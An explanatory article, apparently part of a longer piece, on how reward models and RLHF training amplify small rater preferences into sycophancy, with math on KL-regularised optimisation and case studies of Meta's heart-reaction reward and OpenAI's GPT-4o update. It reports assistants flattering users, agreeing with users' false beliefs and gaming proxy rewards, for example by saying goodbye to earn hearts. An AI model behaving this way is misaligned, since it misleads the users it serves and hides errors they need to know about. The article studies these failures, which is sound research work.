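The reward models chose padded answers and jargon about 26 percentage points more often than people did. Their preference for lists matched people's, although it looks extreme. The sycophancy test is the closest of the five to the business plan. Its questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the altered answers validated that opinion and echoed the user's wording. The reward models chose the altered answers no more often than people did.

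Despite the similar percentages, the reward models and the human majority often preferred different answers. They chose differently in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% we'd expect if each had independently picked the agreeable answer half the time. So the reward models had learned roughly how often people like agreement but not much about when they like it. In the jargon pairs, the two disagreed more than half the time, about as often as we'd expect if their choices were unrelated.

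The reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. In the altered pairs, where jargon was meant to be the only difference, people chose it 20.9% of the time. People probably dislike jargon on its own but want the expertise that often comes with it in ordinary answers. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to the 54.4% in the training data. Something similar may happen with warmth if warm answers in the training data also tend to be more helpful.

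These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 100 questions. GPT-4o may also have changed more than it was asked to. Making an answer "more general and high-level" removes information as well as precision, so people who reject the new answer may be objecting to its substance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three general-purpose language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace raters with such AI judges could therefore get labels that favour agreement more than human labels would. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

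A reward model's preference for agreement is more clearly a problem when the user is wrong about a fact. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, on questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher score in 24–63% of cases. The researchers did not collect human choices for comparison, so raters may share some of this tendency.

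They also tried to remove the habit by deleting the part of each model's internal representation that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing. They couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Inside these models, agreeing with the user seems to be linked to being correct. That makes sense, because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then a good answer.

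Hedging lowers scores too. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. A version of answer B that admitted some doubt about the costs might lose to A for that reason alone. However, *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for exploitable habits in one reward model, using 50 pairs of answers, and lists "quantified uncertainty" among them, along with redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Perhaps doubt expressed as a number, such as "I'm 80% sure", does better because it sounds more expert than "I'm not sure".

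Biases can also reverse. Fein and colleagues tested five models, and the oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, gave correct answers lower scores when they were wordy, sometimes lower than short wrong answers.

Such habits would be easier to find if people could read a reward model's reasons directly. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of thousands of features. As in Movva and colleagues' study, a sparse autoencoder found the features and a language model named them. One feature, which the language model described as technical or analytical content, has a positive weight of about 0.0008. It is still unclear from the name whether the feature responds to correct calculations or to any text that looks like a calculation.

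### Swapping labels at random

All of this assumes that the labels record what raters chose. Wu had found that raters rarely notice when someone swaps their choice, and the second half of *Aligning to Illusions* examines how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu trained two models on the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, one with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa) and one with 2 billion (Gemma). In different runs, Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels, then tested the models on pairs with their original labels.

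The accuracy of the smaller model fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, shrank much sooner. For the smaller model, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when 32.6% were.

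In the invented dataset, randomly swapping labels can shrink the score difference between two answers without changing accuracy. If the better answer wins 75% of the time and someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, its win rate falls to 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The best-fitting score difference falls from 1.1 to 0.62, but the better answer keeps the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't change. With more swaps the difference keeps shrinking, and it reaches zero at 50%.

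With real data and a limited number of labels, some rankings do change. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's ranking reversed on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy hardly changed because nearly as many rankings went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of those reversals might have happened anyway, since two training runs on the same labels rarely produce identical models.

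*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result. A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. As the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half, accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 72.2% to 61.9%, while accuracy on safety questions barely changed. Noisy labels seem to impair a reward model's harder judgements first, since a mistake in reasoning is harder to recognise than a refusal of a dangerous request.

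It also matters which labels are wrong. In two further sets of runs, Wu deliberately chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed it. The smaller model then reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls. That isn't obvious, because the training penalty for a swapped label is larger when the choice was clear. If the result holds up, wrong labels do the most damage on pairs like A and B, where raters waver and mistakes are presumably most common.

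Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of several answers, a method called best-of-N sampling that is a simple substitute for training an assistant. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. Picks by a model trained on clean labels improved by 0.335 points on this scale, and the gain shrank as more labels were wrong. When half the labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random.

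Every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. The highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight, so rising scores are not evidence that the answers are getting better. The judge in this test is also imperfect, because it is a reward model trained on the same data and has whatever biases it learned from those labels. No person checked whether the picks had improved.

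### Noise and tilt

Wu's random swaps are noise: they are as likely to hurt the warm answer as to help it. A tilt pushes labels in one direction. Suppose that careful raters would choose B over A 75% of the time, and compare two ways in which the labels could go wrong:

- **Noise:** someone swaps 40% of the labels at random. B still wins, with 55% of the labels.
- **Tilt:** 40% of the raters don't check the costs and always choose the warmer answer. B now loses, with 45% of the labels.

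The tilt changes fewer labels than the noise (30% compared with 40%), but only the tilt puts the wrong answer first. Random swaps can't do this unless they affect more than half of the labels.

Developers can even correct for noise if they know how common it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the training penalty that does so. Its effect on a win rate $p$, when a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is swapped, is to replace it with

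$$\frac{p - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

In the noisy case, this correction turns 55% back into 75%, the right figure. At a swap rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero because the recorded choices no longer carry any information about which answer raters preferred. If a developer mistook the tilt for noise and applied the same correction, B's share would fall from 45% to 25%, and the reward model would learn an even stronger preference for the warm, wrong answer.

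Collecting more labels also averages out random variation in raters' states but not a lasting shift in one direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. Suppose such a shift raises the chance of choosing one answer from 50% to 53%. In a sample of 100 labels, chance alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be hard to detect. In a sample of 10,000, chance typically moves it by only half a point, and the reward model will learn the shift reliably. They add that this can happen even if raters don't influence each other, as long as their individual leanings don't average to zero. If raters' errors are also correlated, for instance because they work under the same conditions, each extra label adds less information, and the result is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent labels.

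Some raters would still choose the warmer answer after checking its drawbacks, so a tilt toward warmth isn't always a mistake. But their labels look the same as those of raters who would change their minds.

In practice, noise can also bias a reward model. Wu found that the smaller reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.16 when the labels were clean and at 0.29 when 30% were wrong. At 50%, the correlation fell to 0.15, but the scores had shrunk almost to zero. A measure based only on the order of the scores gave 0.39. (Wu's summary compares this figure with the 0.16, although the two measures differ.) Labels swapped half the time carry no information about length, so the model's preference for long answers must have come from its earlier training, the training method or chance patterns in the shuffled labels. If raters choose at random between A and B, the reward model may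 therefore favor whatever is easiest for it to learn to reward instead of staying neutral.

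## How training magnifies a small tilt in the labels

Suppose raters choose between an answer that validates the user's feelings and one that doesn't, and they pick the validating answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model turns this tilt into a score difference of just 0.12 points, since σ(0.12) is 0.53. The finished assistant might become slightly more validating or validate almost everyone, depending largely on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

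### Why more raters don't remove the tilt

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out simple arithmetic for a tilt that many raters share. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a rater would normally pick the validating answer. If something has shifted the judgment behind a fraction $f$ of the labels, and the shift raises that chance by δ, the average chance across all labels is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of the labels come from raters whose chance has risen by 15 percentage points, the average rises from 50% to 53%. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't bring the average back towards 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss strain at work, but the arithmetic is the same for any shared cause, such as raters being unable to judge the costs in a business plan and settling for the friendlier answer.

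Correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift in this model either. It reduces the number of independent opinions, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate with a formula from survey research, the Kish design effect:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of raters, $n$ is the size of each group that works under the same conditions, and ρ measures how alike the judgments within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than those of unrelated raters) to 1 (identical). With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

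If each rater supplies one label, chance typically moves the overall share by 1.6 points when all 1,000 raters are independent, but by about 7 points when they are equivalent to only 48 independent raters. A dataset can then lean 7 points by chance even when raters in general have no such tendency, and the reward model will learn that lean as readily as a real tilt. If the same people were divided into groups of 20, they would be equivalent to about 345 independent raters. Accidental leans would be smaller, but a tilt common to all the groups would remain. The ρ of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it for preference raters.

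### The policy that training aims for

The next step is to find out what the assistant does with a score difference of 0.12. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the policy that achieves the maximum has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which grows with the answer's score $r$, and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. $Z$ is therefore the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the starting model's answers.

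A short proof appears in work by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

$$r = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \lambda \log Z$$

Substituting this for the reward in the quantity that training maximises gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

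The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is π*.

$Z$ cancels out when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda}$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, while two answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds however small $\lambda$ is.

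Now suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers to nervous users are validating, that these score 0.12 points higher, and that rewards are otherwise equal. The starting odds of a validating answer are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At a λ of 0.5, training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.24}$, or 1.27, which raises them to 0.54 and the share of validating answers to 35%. The increase is much larger when λ is smaller.

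| λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of validating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 83% |
| 0.01 | about 165,000 | over 99.99% |

The last three rows are in the range that developers use. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. It also derives the same result in another form. With two possible answers, training raises each answer's share of the raters' votes to the power 1/λ. If raters split 80–20 and λ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

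### How far to trust the 83%

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the 53% exactly, that the same tilt applies to every pair of a validating and a non-validating answer, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes nobody rescales the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Answers can differ in other ways, such as accuracy or length, as long as those differences follow the same pattern in both groups, because they then multiply both sides of the odds by the same factor.

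The first assumption may be too optimistic about reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues concluded from their altered answers that standard reward-model training can magnify subtle patterns in the data before the assistant itself is trained. An earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), reports that making less than 1% of the training data favour a particular format significantly influenced the reward model. It also reports that best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning then exploited the bias.

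By contrast, the assumption that training reaches the optimum probably overstates the effect, since real training stops after a limited number of steps. The 83% is the value at the optimum, and an actual assistant may end up well below it.

Magnification can also be helpful. If 80% of raters recognise the right answer and 20% slip, an assistant that gives the right answer almost every time is better than one that copies the raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. But the formula treats differences of taste the same way. If people are almost evenly split between two synonyms, the optimal policy can still use one nearly every time. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the HH-RLHF data with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and asked it for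 stories about a doctor, it kept giving the doctor the same name.

Raters may also lean slightly towards whatever reads most naturally. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that raters still tended to judge an answer more helpful if a language model gave its wording a higher probability. The researchers write this preference as a bonus of α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplies the probabilities. Putting the bonus into the formula for π* raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/λ, so among equally good answers, the most conventional ones become more likely at the expense of the rest.

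With α at 0.57 and λ at 0.1, that power would be 6.7, which would turn a 60–40 split between two equally good jokes into 94–6. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimates in *Verbalized Sampling* use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because people readily take ease of reading as a sign of truth.

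### Which traits become more common

The calculation with validating answers is a special case of a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. Let $g$ measure any trait of an answer on a limited scale, for example from 0 to 1. Then for a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in the average amount of the trait. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those with more of the trait tend to have a higher $e^{r/\lambda}$. Since $Z$ is always positive, the average rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

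The proof takes two lines. The optimal policy weights each starting answer by $e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, where $Z$ is the starting model's average of $e^{r/\lambda}$, so the new average of the trait $g$ is the starting model's average of $g e^{r/\lambda}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\lambda}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z$. Shapira and colleagues study agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the proof holds for any trait, such as warmth, formality or the number of bullet points.

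For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of starting answers that have the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among answers with and without it. When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is close to $1 + r/\lambda$, and the change is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, divided by λ. A developer can then predict the direction of the change by checking whether answers with the trait score higher on average, which is the mean-gap condition. For the validating answers at a λ of 0.5, this approximation gives a rise of 5.0 points, close to the exact 5.3. At a λ of 0.01 it gives an impossible 252 points.

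A similar result holds for best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The trait's average then changes by

$$N \,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Picking the best of four answers depends only on their ranking, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. If validating answers score 0.12 higher and nothing else affects the score, the best answer is validating 76% of the time, because the other 24% of batches contain no validating answer. A gap of 12 points would give the same result. With real answers, other differences in score would often outweigh 0.12, so the effect would be smaller.

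### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also worked out which patterns of choices create a gap in average reward. Only pairs with one answer that has the trait and one that lacks it contribute directly. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices, the gap equals the average of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ over these pairs, where $P$ is the chance that raters pick the answer with the trait. If the reward model fits the choices poorly, the gap can have the opposite sign from the raters' tilt, unless the tilt is large enough compared with the model's errors.

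One kind of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine out of ten warm answers beat cool ones 60% of the time, but the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Warm answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is 0.09 points below the cool answers' average, because the gushing ones lose so often that they get a very low score.

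Very weak optimisation would therefore make warm answers slightly rarer. But at a λ of 0.5, they would rise from 30% to 46%, because training would have practically eliminated the gushing answers and made the moderately warm ones more common. A developer who looked only at the average reward would have wrongly expected warm answers to become rarer.

Raters could favour agreement with a user's mistake for at least two reasons. They may know the answer is wrong but prefer it because it feels supportive or saves the user embarrassment, or they may share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs have the most effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as visitors to LMArena do, but they haven't tested this.

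### Does the predicted drift happen?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They took questions from factual tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user in two ways. In one version, the user suggests an answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In the other, the assistant has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

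For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 128 answers, instructing it to support the user's position in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models then scored the answers. These had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than those that corrected the user. On these prompts, optimising the reward would push the assistant towards the user's mistake. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

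The researchers then used best-of-N sampling with a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only on example answers. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The theorem guarantees that the right covariance predicts the direction, but the experiment also showed that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers held for answers that another model wrote without such instructions.

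The same Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show that a reward gap caused the difference.

Some of the measured gap may have arisen because the reward models rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement. A model told to support the user probably writes more encouragingly than one told to correct mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A few prompts also contain no mistake to agree with, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

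### When a tilt doesn't spread

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula means that training has little effect on a trait when the starting model hardly varies on it. If only 0.1% of the model's answers are validating, the 0.12-point advantage raises their share to about 1.1% at a λ of 0.05, compared with a rise from 30% to 83% in the earlier example. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is protected from sycophancy in the same way. This protection weakens as λ falls, and at a λ of 0.01 even the 0.1% would grow to more than 99%.

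A trait can also become less common, even if answers with it score higher on average, when a few answers without it score higher still. Suppose every warm answer scores 1, while nine out of ten cool answers score 0 and the tenth, which is outstanding, scores 2. Warm answers have the higher average, and at a λ of 1 their share rises from 30% to 42%. At a λ of 0.1, their share falls to about 0.02%, because nearly all the answers are now outstanding cool ones. If careful raters reward an answer like B strongly enough when it catches a serious error, stronger optimisation could favour B over a merely pleasant A. It can also reduce accuracy if a few flattering answers get extremely high scores. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel any rise in agreement.

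A preference in the reward scores doesn't always change the model's answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes DPO training on MultiPref, a dataset whose raters had often disagreed about formatting. Training created a reward gap of about 0.07 in favour of answers with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. But a model with 8 billion parameters used markdown in 56.0% of its answers before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

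Formatting did spread in another experiment. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares sample answers from a Llama and a Gemma model before and after DPO training on an ordinary reward model's judgments. After training, both models wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks. These are selected examples, so they show that a habit can grow during training, but not how often this happens.

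Holding back one habit can encourage another. *BA-DPO* describes a method designed to stop answers from growing longer. The method cut answers to 138 tokens, but the share with markdown rose to 70%. The paper attributes this rise to the pressure on length moving to formatting.

### From one personality to every conversation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of them came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of responses, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

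OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The case is therefore evidence about how optimisation responds to a tilted reward, not about how raters' labels become tilted.

Although the reward applied only to Nerdy conversations, goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. The formula for π* doesn't account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for every conversation. According to OpenAI, some of the model's own answers also became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward,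 but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

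## When users' reactions become the reward

OpenAI designed the reward behind the goblins itself. A company can also base rewards on users' reactions, because chat apps often let people respond to an answer with a thumb or a heart. These clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people who use the assistant, whose preferences may differ from those of paid raters following a company's guidelines.

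A click is harder to interpret than a rater's choice, though. Suppose the nervous user with the business plan receives only answer A, feels reassured and clicks the heart. The user hasn't seen answer B and doesn't know about the cost error, so the click doesn't show that A is better than an answer that points out the error. The click may not even be a reaction to A, since the user might be in a good mood or relieved to have finished the plan.

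Influences like these mostly cancel out in a comparison. To see why, write the chance of a heart as

$$P(\text{heart}) = \sigma(u + r)$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $u$ stands for everything else that makes a heart more or less likely, such as the user's habits and the occasion. A rater who compares two answers brings the same $u$ to both, so it drops out of the difference between the scores. In a single click it remains, and a reward model can mistake the effect of the occasion for the effect of the answer. Suppose users give hearts to 0.3% of answers at the end of a pleasant chat and 0.1% of answers at other times, whatever the answers say. If the assistant says goodbye only at the end of pleasant chats, its goodbyes will get hearts three times as often as its answers in mid-conversation, although nobody clicked because of the goodbye.

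The people who click may also be unusual. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks a thumbs-up button, but sees frustration as the obvious reason for a thumbs-down. Users who click are also always rating answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer.

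### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Meta tried using reactions as a reward for its assistant, Meta AI, whose users can hold a finger on a message and choose "Love". In their paper on the experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that choosing which reaction to train on often begins with "vibes", but they also checked their choice against the company's records. A 10-percentage-point higher share of "Love" among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that the answers marked "Love" brought anyone back, since people who already like an assistant will both use that reaction more and return more often.

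Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples and made sure 10% of them had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. Most of the zeros came from users who hadn't reacted, so a zero is weak evidence of whether they liked the answer.

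Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single answers instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining answers good or bad. A reward model trained on these answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained in the usual way, and the gap nearly closed beyond 100,000 examples. But this removes only one of the difficulties, because raters had still seen both answers when they judged them, and they had judged every pair rather than one message in a thousand.

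The heart predictor forecast users' reactions well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score the answers of ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each version on real users. That is a strong result, but it rests on ten points. Meta also had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, and a predictor can fail once a model is trained to score well on it.

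Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the heart predictor a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
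| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more of them per million prompts. The smaller increase, about 97 per million, is only just distinguishable from chance. The evidence for it may be even weaker than that, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have written many.

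Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that raters would prefer a typical answer from the first model to one from the third about 56% of the time, which is a real but limited loss.

Most visibly, the assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

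The model also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user greets the assistant mid-conversation. The original model says hello and asks how it can help, while the high-scoring reply says it was nice to chat and wishes the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the strongest reward for hearts said goodbye repeatedly. The reward model's input included the preceding conversation, so it could in principle have learned that users gave hearts because the conversation was ending, but it evidently attributed them partly to the farewell itself.

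Han and colleagues found that users often gave hearts to encouraging messages, but also to factual answers they thought were correct. The reward model learned much more about the encouraging messages than about the factual answers. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone or style. They warn that developers who used it alone to approve new models would overvalue "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". The model was also poor at judging refusals, because users rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down, even when it should. Filtering some of this data out of the training set hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

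### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with clicks was more public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

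The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, improvements to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

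An invented calculation shows how a new reward can do this without making the old one any worse. Suppose the primary reward scores answer B 0.3 points above A because B catches the cost error, while the thumbs reward scores A 1 point above B. If the thumbs reward has a weight of $w$ and the primary reward a weight of $1 - w$, A comes out ahead as soon as

$$w \times 1 > (1 - w) \times 0.3$$

which happens when $w$ exceeds 23%. At 20% the assistant still learns to mention the error, and at 25% it learns to leave it out. After that, strong optimisation can turn a small advantage into a habit, as Shapira and colleagues proved.

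Others have been more definite about the cause than OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times* and concluded in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Lambert suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account, but neither is backed by an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI had also used thumbs before. Its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of training and says that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The flattery may therefore have come more from how OpenAI used the thumbs in this update than from using them at all.

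### The testers who thought it felt off

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and others kept the old one. Users of the new version seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day.

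OpenAI informally calls the third check a "vibe check". Experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to a new model to see whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Some of them said this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the positive numbers and decided to launch. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call".

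Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the Model Behavior team found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the newspaper's account is right, some testers named the problem and didn't just call the model "off".

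Even the complaint about tone was a useful clue, because the gushing tone came with bad advice. The testers may have noticed the tone before they could describe what was wrong with the advice.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the testers noticed something that its other checks missed, but its testing methods suggest some reasons. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people who give ratings will do well in a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The testers' impressions had no such link to the new reward. The testers also knew the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, and had probably used enough earlier versions to notice a change, while a typical user sees one version and reacts to one answer.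 They also weren't asking the model for reassurance about their own business plans, so they had less reason to enjoy the flattery.

None of this gave OpenAI much to act on. The company couldn't tell from "slightly off" how serious the problem was or what would fix it. Its release process had no sycophancy test to measure the impression, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Unlike a failed safety test, a flaw in a model's behaviour also wasn't a reason to stop a launch under OpenAI's rules. As Lambert puts it, researchers tend "to trust the measurable over the gut check".

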